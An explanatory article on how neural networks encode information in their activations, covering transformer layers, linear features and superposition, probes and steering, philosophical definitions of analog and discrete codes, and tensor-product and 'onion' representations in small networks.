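# How neural networks store information in their activations: analog, discrete and unreported content

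## What activations are and how researchers read them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the lists of numbers it produces along the way are its activations. In a language model, they hold information the network has computed about the text so far, such as its language or the length of the current line. Nobody designs the code these numbers form. It emerges as a by-product of training, which sets the network's weights (the fixed numbers it multiplies by) to improve its predictions, so researchers have to decipher it. They have yet to settle whether the code is graded like the position of a dial, discrete like a word, or a mixture, and how a network can hold a piece of content and act on it without putting it into words.

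### One prompt, layer by layer

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models in *Speech and Language Processing*. A short prompt can illustrate how a transformer works. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". To answer, the model had to work out that the animal was a spider, which the prompt never names.

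The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt has about eleven. An embedding table then maps each token, such as "spins" or "webs", to its own learned vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added to it. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers communicate only through it.

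Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At the last position, "is", the head compares that position's query with the key of every position so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the value vectors. It then multiplies this sum by another learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at "is". A head whose query at "is" matches the keys at "spins" and "webs" therefore copies some information about those words to "is".

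The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and adds the result back to the stream. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that modern transformers rescale the vector to a standard size before each part. This matters for dial-like codes because the next part receives only the proportions between the numbers, so doubling every number in the stream would not change its input.

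After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "8" gets the highest score. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers could read it from the activations in the middle layers.

Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one position. Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers and a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide, so the spider prompt would produce close to a million numbers in that stream alone.

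### What the network keeps for later words

To produce the word after "8", the model appends "8" to the text and runs the layers again, but only at the new position. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) explains that a first pass computes the keys and values for the whole prompt and stores them in the key–value cache, and each new token then adds one more pair per layer. The model discards the queries, the MLP's neuron values, the stream vectors and the scores of every token other than "8".

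That sounds like a heavy loss, but the keys and values are themselves just projections of the stream. Qasim and colleagues rebuilt them exactly from stored stream vectors, which on Gemma 3-4B take up 5 KB per token against 136 KB for the cache. Six models of up to 4 billion parameters generated the same thirty tokens with the cache and without it. The result follows from the architecture, so the experiment is closer to a check of the arithmetic than to a discovery. (It has one wrinkle: in layers where attention reaches back over a limited window, rebuilding the keys also takes the position within the window.)

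Information that the model doesn't write out can still pass from one position in a text to later ones, but depth limits which layers it can reach. Each layer reads only its own keys and values, so a result computed in a late layer can reach later positions only at that depth or beyond. It can return to the first layer only through a token that the model outputs.

### Features as directions

What do the numbers in an activation stand for? A single one rarely means anything by itself. The usual starting point is an old observation about word embeddings: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". A direction in the space seems to correspond to gender. (The trick is less reliable than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of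 such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.)

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this into a general picture. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and each feature has its own direction. The activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

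Here h is the activation, each w is a direction and each x is a strength. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks build activations this way. It covers only how features combine into an activation; the features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the text. The main argument for it is that every layer begins with a linear operation, so a later neuron can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has a direction, and needs more steps if it does not.

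Researchers disagree about how much of an activation the linear representation hypothesis covers. In its strong version, all features are directions, but Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is true but hard to refute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

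Whether a code looks linear also depends on how one defines the feature. Lee and colleagues recount the case of OthelloGPT, a small transformer that earlier researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time. The same kind of readout reached 99% when the stones were labelled "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move. Because the player to move alternates, one labelling is the other with its sign flipped on every second turn. A single direction that separates "mine" from "yours" therefore cannot also separate black from white across turns.

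### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. A network with three features to store and two numbers to store them in has to let the directions overlap, and superposition is the name for storing more features than there are dimensions in this way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the smallest interesting case: three directions 120 degrees apart, for instance w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the activation with its direction and then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With some strengths filled in:

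| Strengths stored | Activation | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0 | (0.5, 0.52) | 0.5, 0.2, −0.7 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, recovery is exact because the ReLU removes the false reading of −0.4 that the feature produces on each of the others. With two active, each lowers the other's reading, an effect called interference, and 0.8 and 0.6 come back as 0.5 and 0.2. A better decoder could recover the original strengths, because (0.8, 0.6, 0) is the only combination without negative strengths that fits the activation and leaves at least one feature out. In the last row, the three equal strengths cancel and produce the same activation as an input with no features, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

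No other arrangement would make the total squared overlap smaller. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. In this case the minimum is 1.5, and the even spacing reaches it.

So superposition helps only if features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were constantly active, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

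The number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, but how many features a network can use at once depends on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the theory, if k features are active together, a single linear readout needs a width that grows nearly with the square of k, whereas a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width roughly proportional to k. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes representing features linearly from being able to read them linearly, and finds that a network that meets both requirements can still store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons.

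Such packing would certainly be useful in large transformers, because halfway up a fifty-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one. But Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" what their toy results imply for real networks, and nobody has a list of a trained language model's true features to check against.

### Tools for reading and editing

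A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from activations; the Othello readouts were probes. A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may distinguish nouns from verbs only by detecting which word is present, because word and category are correlated. Researchers must also choose the property before they train a probe, which isn't necessary with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Researchers then inspect the texts that make each entry active. How far they can trust these dictionaries is a separate question.

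Other tools change an activation while the network runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, researchers found a dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its strength pushed the model's output towards the bridge. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction. A swap measures how much of each of two directions an activation contains, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged.

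In the spider prompt, swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction at every position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The researchers found both directions with the Jacobian lens, a method that links each vocabulary token to a direction that makes the model more likely to say it. Across fifty similar prompts with the same model, such swaps put the expected answer first in 70% of trials.

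### Decodable, used, reportable

Detecting from an activation, with a probe, that a passage is in Spanish does not show that the network uses this information or that the model could report it if asked. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from statistical presence in the activation up to an account that predicts the network's behavior in cases the account was not fitted to. A successful probe supports a claim only near the bottom of this scale, and none of the six levels concerns whether the model can report the feature.

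A probe's accuracy in reading information from activations does not reliably show whether the network uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions showing the objects, but overwriting those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, overwriting them changed the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where the model answered incorrectly, a probe on the final layer picked the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

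The Spanish passage is a real example, from the same work as the spider prompt, in which all three notions differ. The researchers took eight short passages whose language was evident but never stated, and gave the model four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the text, or say whether the text switches language partway. They could read the name of the language from the activations about equally often in all four. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations across the question's tokens. The model now answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and correctly answered that a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

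Continuing a text in Spanish requires some information about its language, so that information must have reached the continuation by a route that the swap left intact. The copy that the researchers could decode determined what the model reported but had little effect on what it wrote. The other route is less clear. The edit covered only the question, so the continuation may have drawn on the unedited activations of the passage through attention. The experiment also doesn't show whether the code is analog or discrete, because swapping one whole value for another would work equally well with either.

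## What would make an activation code analog or discrete

An experiment can distinguish an analog code from a discrete one only where the two would produce different behavior. Finding such a case requires a definition of "analog" that applies to a vector of a few thousand numbers. Philosophers have argued about the definition since the 1960s, mostly with thermometers and clocks in mind. Defining analog as continuous is the most natural choice, but it is useless for activations.

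### Gaps, magnitudes and steps

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman described analog systems as dense, meaning that there is always a third mark between any two marks and a third content between any two contents. In a digital system, gaps separate the marks, so a user can always tell which mark is present, a property Goodman called differentiation. For example, an ideal column of mercury is dense, while the display of a digital clock is not.

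David Lewis's *Analog and Digital* (1971) gives a counterexample to Goodman's account. A fluid runs from one vessel to another at a rate proportional to y, for a time proportional to x, so the amount that passes is x times y. If the fluid is a liquid, anyone would call the machine an analog computer. If it consists of round one-gram metal pellets, the amounts come in whole grams with gaps between them, but the machine multiplies in the same way. Lewis concluded that Goodman's account misclassifies such cases as digital. He also criticized the textbook formula that analog representation uses physical magnitudes to represent numbers. He thought it was true but failed to distinguish analog from digital computers, which must also use physical magnitudes. He proposed counting only magnitudes that are basic, or nearly so, in the terms of physics.

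The pellets show that a code can be analog without being dense, and the reverse is also possible. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (Lee, Myers and Rabin, 2022) describes a map that uses infinitely many shades of red for infinitely many population densities, with the shades assigned at random. Shade 42 might stand for 670 people per square kilometer, shade 42.1 for 11, and shade 42.01 for 927. The code is dense because it has no gaps, but it isn't analog, because knowing the approximate shade gives no idea of the population density.

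Density is even more flawed as a test for activations, because it can't distinguish an analog code from a discrete one in the same network. Every code built from activations has a dense medium if activations are real numbers, and a medium with gaps if they are the finite-precision numbers a computer stores.

The definition of analog that best handles representations that change in steps comes from the philosopher Corey Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* (2026). A representation is analog, on this definition, when the amount of some property in it specifies the amount of the thing represented, and the property never decreases as the thing represented increases. Any change in the representation must reflect a change in the quantity, but a change in the quantity smaller than some resolution may leave the representation the same. Maley's example is a thermometer whose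 column moves only in steps of one centimeter, one for each degree. It has 101 heights for infinitely many temperatures, but it is still analog because a higher column means a higher temperature. A digital thermometer's display is not analog, because going from 14 to 15 replaces one pattern of digits with another, and neither pattern is greater.

In an analog code, more of something in the activation means more of something in the world. A dial has this kind of order, but a word doesn't. An analog code need not be continuous. The second hand of a ticking watch moves in discrete steps, but it is still analog because its angle increases with the number of seconds. A discrete code also need not be digital. A code with an unrelated direction for each animal would be discrete but not digital, because it has no symbols arranged in places like the digits of a number.

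However, any one-to-one mapping preserves order if we can choose the order freely. Maley imagines mapping 0 °C to a height of 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm. This mapping preserves order if we define a peculiar "ordering" of heights in which 44 comes after 12 and 5 comes after 44. Maley rules this out by requiring that the heights be ordered by their own greater-than relation. Similarly, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the peculiar ordering, so its success in reading temperature from an activation would not show that the activation holds temperature in order.

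### The medium and the operations that use it

Matthew Katz argued in *Analog and Digital Representation* (2008) that whether a representation is analog or digital depends on its format, not its medium, and can also depend on who is using the system. In a neural network, the users are the later layers.

In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo define a format as a set of constraints on the computations that a system can carry out. Inner constraints fix which values each part can take, and outer constraints fix how the value of one part limits the values of others. They compare this to action figures. Some have arms that stop at any angle and others have arms that click between fixed positions, which is a difference in inner constraints. On some figures, moving one leg also moves the other, which is an outer constraint. Only differences that affect the computation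 count toward the format. The voltage on a wire in a computer varies continuously, but the circuits downstream respond only to which of two ranges it falls in, so the wire carries a 0 or a 1.

Real-valued activations therefore don't settle whether a code is analog or discrete. A direction in the residual stream can have strength 0.7 or 0.71, but if every later operation distinguishes only between values above and below 0.5, the code has two states. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* similarly distinguishes the number of dimensions in which a medium can vary from the dimensions that operations are sensitive to when they use it to represent. Adding dimensions to the medium does not by itself add operations that use them. An activation of 2,560 numbers could hold a code with two dimensions, or with none that form a scale.

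Rounding also doesn't settle whether a code is analog or discrete. Many language models run in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Near 50, the numbers it can store are 0.25 apart, so a length that stood for a number would change in steps, like the column in Maley's thermometer. At 257 the steps are 2 wide, and the length rounds to 256. The code becomes coarser, but a greater length still never stands for a smaller number. Nor does knowing that one level of the machine is continuous or discrete tell us which the next level is. Continuous voltages carry discrete bits, the bits make up numbers that behave almost continuously, and those numbers may in turn make up a code that is either analog or discrete.

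Maley and Mallory disagree about whether the definition should include the operations performed on a representation. Maley wants to keep the two separate. In his view, a photograph is an analog representation even though it computes nothing. He also holds that structural representation, in which relations among the parts of a representation match relations among the things represented, as on a map, is just analog representation in more than one dimension. Mallory had required a one-to-one match between representations and things represented. He now agrees with Maley that this was too strict, because it would prevent a system from having two representations of the same thing. But he still thinks that a structural representation needs an operation that works on the relations themselves. His example is attention, whose dot products make the relations between vectors at different positions available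 to the computation. A recurrent network, which compresses a text into a single running vector, has no such operation.

This matters less in practice than it seems to. We know what photographs are for because people made them for a purpose, but nobody designed the code in a language model. Maley himself says that in systems we don't understand, such as large language models, researchers have to look at downstream effects to establish that something is a representation at all.

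### Forty and sixty

Suppose a network has to store a whole number from 0 to 99, such as 40. It could give each number its own direction, with all hundred at right angles, and switch on only the direction for 40. It could use a single direction and represent the number by length, with 99 at length 1 and 40 at 40/99. It could place the numbers around a circle, 3.6° apart, so that 40 sits at 144°. Or it could use ten directions for the tens digit and ten more for the units digit, and switch on one from each set.

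All four codes use real-valued vectors, and a suitable probe can recover the number from any of them. They differ in what happens when the activations for 40 and 60 are averaged. On the line, the average is exactly the activation for 50. On the circle, the average points at 180°, the angle for 50, but it lies inside the circle, with a length of cos 36° (about 0.81) instead of 1. With separate directions, the average contains 40 and 60 at half strength each and has no component along the direction for 50. With digit slots, the tens slot contains 4 and 6 at half strength each and has no component along the direction for 5, while the units slot contains 0 at full strength.

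The average breaks what Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo call an outer constraint in every code except the line. The circle requires its two coordinates to form a vector of fixed length, and the other two codes require that only one direction in a group be on.

The line and the circle both give 50 here, so we need another pair of numbers to tell them apart. Averaging the activations for 5 and 95 gives 50 on the line but 0 on the circle, where 5 and 95 are close together on either side of 0. Averaging the activations for 25 and 75 on the circle cancels them completely, leaving no angle to read.

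Maley counts a circular representation such as a clock hand as analog, because its angle grows as time passes. Lee, Myers and Rabin point out that definitions based on greater and less have trouble with circular properties such as hue. No hue is greater than another, yet a photograph that represents hues by hues is surely analog. They ask instead whether relations of any kind among the representations correspond to relations among the things represented. On that view, a circle suits the days of the week but suits ordinary numbers less well, because it puts 99 next to 0.

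None of these readings follows from the vectors alone. Suppose the next operation multiplies the activation along each of the hundred separate directions by that direction's number and adds up the results. Half of 40 plus half of 60 is 50, so the blend gives 50. The digit slots also give 50 if the operation multiplies each tens digit by ten. This illustrates Katz's remark about users, since the same activation is ambiguous for an operation that picks the strongest direction but gives a number for one that takes a weighted sum.

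If a linear probe correctly reads 40 from one activation and 60 from another, it must read 50 from their average, whatever the code, because a linear function of an average is the average of the function's values. The reading of 50 therefore doesn't show whether the code is analog or discrete. To learn something about the format, one has to put the average back into the network and see what the network does with it.

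(The line has a difficulty of its own. Because transformers rescale the vector before each part of a layer, a length can carry information only when the rest of the vector provides something to compare it with.)

### What noise does to each code

To compare the four codes fairly, we first scale them so that no activation is longer than 1. We then keep 40 fixed, add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every coordinate, and read off the nearest valid number.

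On the line, neighboring numbers are 0.01 apart, the typical error is about 5, and the reading is exactly right about 8% of the time. On the circle, neighbors are 0.063 apart, so the typical error is less than 1 and the reading is exactly right a little under half the time. The nearest wrong number is 1.4 away with separate directions and 1.0 away in the digit slots, so those two codes practically never fail at this level of noise.

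These codes do fail if the noise grows, and their errors differ. On a line, 40 might be read as 38 or 43. With separate directions, all 99 wrong numbers are equally likely, and a wrong reading of 40 is off by 26 on average. Digit slots usually get only one digit wrong, so 40 becomes 70 or 43 but seldom 73. On the circle, errors are small steps around the rim, so a number is usually mistaken for a nearby one, but 99 can become 0.

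"Noise tolerance" can mean making few errors or making only small ones, and no code in this set is best at both. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* (2023), describes codes in which similar states stand for similar contents, as when similar firing rates in a neuron stand for similar numbers of items. Mallory, citing Shea, gives small errors as a reason for a system to have such a code. The advantage of a discrete code is that a later layer can repair it. If the value along the direction for 40 has fallen to 0.9 and the values along some others have risen to 0.1, the layer can restore the exact original. If the code instead stores numbers as positions along a line, a slightly damaged 40 is identical to an undamaged 41, so a later layer can't detect the error from the activation.

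The sturdier codes need more dimensions. Separate directions take 100 and the digit slots take 20, while the circle takes two and the line takes one. A network short of dimensions might use superposition to pack the hundred directions into fewer dimensions, but the directions would then overlap and the code would lose some of its tolerance.

Only the digit slots have parts that can be swapped. Swapping the tens digits of 47 and 62 gives 67 and 42, both activations that the network could have produced itself. Having separate parts also makes averages ambiguous. In the slots, the average of 47 and 62 is exactly the same vector as the average of 42 and 67, because it doesn't record which tens digit went with which units digit. The two averages differ when each number has its own direction. Tensor products, which tie each symbol to its place, address this ambiguity.

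For later operations that look for the strongest direction, the length or the angle, the predictions are:

| Code | Average of 40 and 60 | Errors when they occur | Effect of growing noise | Recombination of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | 40 and 60 at half strength, nothing at 50 | Any other number, equally often | Almost none, then sudden failure | No parts |
| Line | 50 | Nearby numbers | Precision falls steadily | No parts |
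| Circle | 50, with length 0.81 | Nearby numbers, with 99 next to 0 | Precision falls steadily, from a better start | No parts |
| Digit slots | Tens digit split between 4 and 6, units digit 0 | Usually one wrong digit | Almost none, then sudden failure | Digits move freely between numbers |

Single entries in this table are weak evidence, so making a case takes several of the predictions together. A network that stored each digit as a length within its own slot would pass the 40-and-60 test as if it stored the whole number on a line, because halfway between a tens digit of 4 and one of 6 is 5. Averaging 39 and 41 would reveal the difference, because it puts 3.5 in the tens slot and 5 in the units slot, and an operation that rounds each slot then gets 35 or 45 instead of 40. Error patterns can also mislead, since a model may confuse 40 with 41 because the two occur in similar sentences, even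 without any noise in the activation.

### If it is all a matter of degree

Real codes can fall between these types, as colors can fall between red and orange. In the example of the hundred separate directions, the direction for 40 could overlap a little with those for 39 and 41, slightly less with those for 38 and 42, and so on. As the overlaps grow, errors begin to fall on nearby numbers, and the average of the directions for 40 and 60 begins to resemble the direction for 50. At some point it is more natural to describe the code as a curve with numbers along it.

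Lee, Myers and Rabin treat being analog as a matter of degree and offer three measures of it. Mirroring is the share of a system in which relations among representations match relations among contents. Mass is the number of representations that those relations distinguish. Purity is mass divided by the sum of mass and the number of arbitrary labels. A simple hybrid code gives each decade its own unrelated direction and represents the units digit by the length along that direction. The length must start above zero, because a length of zero would lose the decade too. Relations of length match relations of size, so mirroring is 1. The code has ten distinguishable lengths and ten arbitrary labels, so its mass is 10 and its purity is 10/(10 + 10), or one half. The plain line scores 1 for mirroring, 1 for purity and 100 for mass, and the separate directions score zero on all three.

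They don't combine the measures into one total, which seems wise, and they allow one part of a system to be analog while another is not. In their example of a colored thermometer, the height of the column gives the temperature and its color gives the cloud cover, but only the height is analog. An activation could easily work the same way, representing the language of a text with an arbitrary direction and the length of the current line with a graded quantity. Mallory expects language models to use several formats at once, and "a mixture" is a good answer as long as one can say which part uses which format.

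Applying the measures requires knowing the rules by which activations get their meaning, and a trained network does not come with those rules. Lee, Myers and Rabin compare two maps that use the same hundred shades of red for the same hundred population densities. One uses the rule "darker means denser", while the other uses a list of a hundred separate assignments that happen to come out in the same order. They call the first analog and the second symbolic, even though each shade stands for the same density on both maps. In a network, the corresponding question is whether later layers handle all the values with one operation or have learned a separate response to each.

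Whether a layer applies a single rule to all numbers or has a separate response for each can be tested. Lee, Myers and Rabin argue that analog systems are easier to learn, because one rule covers many cases, while symbolic systems are easier to revise one entry at a time. If a layer uses a single rule, it should handle a number that never occurred in training, and changing its response to 50 should also change its responses to 49 and 51. If it has a hundred separate responses, it should fail on the new number, and changing its response to 50 should leave the others unchanged. It also follows that some things, such as the identity of an animal, are unlikely to have an analog code in any network, because they have much less of an order for the code to use than counts and positions do.

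A more radical objection is that the vocabulary itself is flawed. *The Analog-Digital Distinction Fails to Explain the Perception-Thought Distinction* argues that the distinction is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain how perception differs from thought, and that formats differ in how a system processes information. In *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani blame analogies with words, pictures and maps, which people make to communicate. No one inside a network looks at a map, and the network's later parts respond mechanically to its earlier ones. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani recall Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that thoughts recombine as sentences do, that this takes a language-like format, and that neural networks mostly lack one and so cannot be a model of the mind. Later networks came close to such recombination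 without explicit symbols or rules. It was therefore too quick to infer that something works like a sentence because its parts recombine, and readers could make the same mistake with the last column of the table.

Lee, Myers and Rabin consider a similar worry, that the debate is just about a word. They reply that the theorists are all trying to define the same real kind of representation, and that some definitions capture it better than others. That may be true for thermometers. For activations, a simpler reply is that we can drop both words and keep the table. The network's behavior determines whether averaging two activations gives a usable third one and whether the errors fall nearby, whatever we call the circle.

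Part of the complaint still holds, because an activation's format depends on the operations that use it. One attention head might respond only to whether the stored number exceeds 50, while a neuron in the same layer adds the number to another. The activation is then a two-state code for the head and a graded one for the neuron. In the Spanish passage example, the same text affected the model's answers by one route and its continuation by another, and two such routes need not use the same format. If a model treats the average of the activations for 40 and 60 as 50 when doing a sum, the same vector may still act as an incoherent mixture of 40 and 60 when the model has to copy the number.

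## Symbolic and continuous codes in theory and in small networks

The word vectors for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" add up to the same total. To distinguish the sentences, a network must also store which word fills which position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. In 1990, two years after Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks mostly lack a language-like format, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a way for ordinary vectors to have one.

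### Binding words to positions

In Smolensky's scheme, the tensor product representation, each word (a filler) has a vector and each position (a role) has another. To bind a word to a position, one multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the position's vector and arranges the products in a table, written f ⊗ r. The code for the sentence is the sum of these tables:

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

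Two requirements lead to this formula. The code for a whole should be the sum of the codes for its parts, so that a network can add or remove one part without disturbing the others. The code for a part should also be linear in the word and in the position separately, so that a blend of two words in one position gets the same blend of their codes. Any binding rule with this linearity is a linear function of the table of products, so no such rule can preserve information that the table loses.

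Take cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Sum | 4, 3 | 3, 1 |

To recover the subject from the sum, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The vector (1, −1) works. Its dot products with the two rows are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (1, 2), or "cats". The reversed sentence has the rows (4, 1) and (3, 2), and the same vector extracts (3, 1), or "dogs". Recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. (Using the subject role itself, (1, 0), would not work here. It gives (4, 3), which is both words added together.)

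The digit slots from the two-digit example are a small tensor product representation, with "tens" and "units" as roles. With only these two roles, the average of the representations of 47 and 62 is the same as the average for 42 and 67. Telling the two pairs apart requires a third factor in each product, which marks the number a digit belongs to.

A tensor product code can be either analog or discrete. The subject position could hold (2, 1.5), halfway between "cats" and "dogs", and (1, −1) would still recover that vector exactly. If the fillers were quantities along a line, the code's parts could swap positions and each would hold a graded value, so the code would be both symbolic in Smolensky's sense and analog.

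### Fitting the structure to trained networks

Smolensky thought the networks of 1990 were too weak to learn representations of language, so he could not check whether training alone would produce this structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2026) tests this with a method called DISCOVER.

The method needs a trained network with an encoder, which compresses an input such as a list of letters into a vector, and a decoder, which produces the output from that vector. The researchers first choose a set of roles, such as each letter's place counted from the left. They then approximate the encoder's vector with the formula W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b, where f is the vector for a letter, called the filler, and r is the vector for its role. The sum is a table of numbers, which W and b convert to the size of the encoder's vector.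 With 20 numbers per letter and 20 per role, the table has 400 entries, and W reduces them to the encoder's 64. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to make the approximation as close as possible. Finally, the researchers discard the encoder, feed the formula's vectors to the original decoder, and count how often the whole output is correct.

They applied DISCOVER to four kinds of network: multilayer perceptrons, transformers, transformers whose decoder sees only one vector, and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update a single running vector as each token arrives. The networks had learned to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When roles were based on each letter's position from both ends of the list, the decoders were right more than 99% of the time on average in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% of the time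 in the other. Giving every letter the same role failed. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain the success, because 729 roles based on neighboring letters did worse than the 21 based on position from both ends.

A good fit still doesn't prove that a network binds letters to positions. McCoy and colleagues built an encoder that gave each pair of letter and position its own random vector, so that "C in third place" had nothing in common with "C in second place". DISCOVER still fitted it well. The researchers could distinguish this encoder from one with real binding only by leaving certain pairs out of the fitting and then testing on them. The fitted formula predicted the missing vectors for the encoder with real binding but not for the one with random vectors. The trained letter networks mostly passed this stricter test, except for the ordinary transformer that interleaved lists.

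The fit was also worse for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the input order doesn't matter. The best set of roles gave 87% for the transformer and 93.5% for the GRU, and giving all letters the same role worked reasonably well. Networks seem to learn this structure mainly when the task requires it.

### Position as magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found small networks in which positions have no directions of their own. They trained GRUs with between 48 and 1,024 numbers in the running vector to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. Every size learned the task, and the smallest reached 95% accuracy.

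The researchers then looked for a separate subspace for each position, a set of directions that only that position uses. They replaced a subspace's contents with those from another sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. This worked every time at 1,024 and 91% of the time at 512, but never at 48 or 64.

The difference lies in the gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each new input enters the running vector. In the small networks, all the gates close gradually and together, so each token enters at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), and the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "aba" becomes (1.01, 0.1). The decoder finds the largest component and outputs a. The network receives that output as its next input and uses it to subtract a at full scale, which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The second component is now the largest, so the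 decoder outputs b, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network peels off one layer at a time. In this simplified version, they resemble decimal numerals, in which a digit's place also fixes its scale.

Standard probes miss information that the network stores in this code and uses. In the simplified version, the roles are just the numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so no linear operation can respond to one of them and ignore the others. In the trained networks, probes that tried to predict all positions at once failed, even when they were nonlinear, but a probe that identified and removed one token at a time was almost perfect.

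The example also shows how a code can be part analog and part discrete. Position is analog by Maley's definition, because a smaller scale always means a later place. But peeling works only if the tokens are discrete. If a token could enter at any strength, a value of 1.1 in the first component might mean the token *a* in both of the first two places or a single, stronger *a* in the first.

To test the account, Csordás and colleagues changed one token in a stored sequence by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the token's position. The networks then output the edited sequence 83% of the time at size 48 and 87% at size 64. A control that removed the exponential shrinking reached 21% at size 64.

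The same edit also worked about 95% of the time in the two largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edit can imitate these networks because the networks' gates also close in order, only more sharply. So a successful edit shows that the activation responds as predicted, but a rival account may predict the same response.

A follow-up suggests that magnitude is only part of the code. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied a small recurrent network that repeats English words sound by sound. A given sound's contribution shrank at later positions, as in the onion code, but its direction also turned steadily. Edits that accounted for the turning produced the intended non-word 72% of the time, against 63% with the original onion formula, and the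 advantage came mostly from late positions, where the scales are close together. The edits succeeded more often (87%) when the researchers excluded targets with sound sequences absent from the training words. The study covered one trained network of one size, so it's unclear how common this spiral pattern is.

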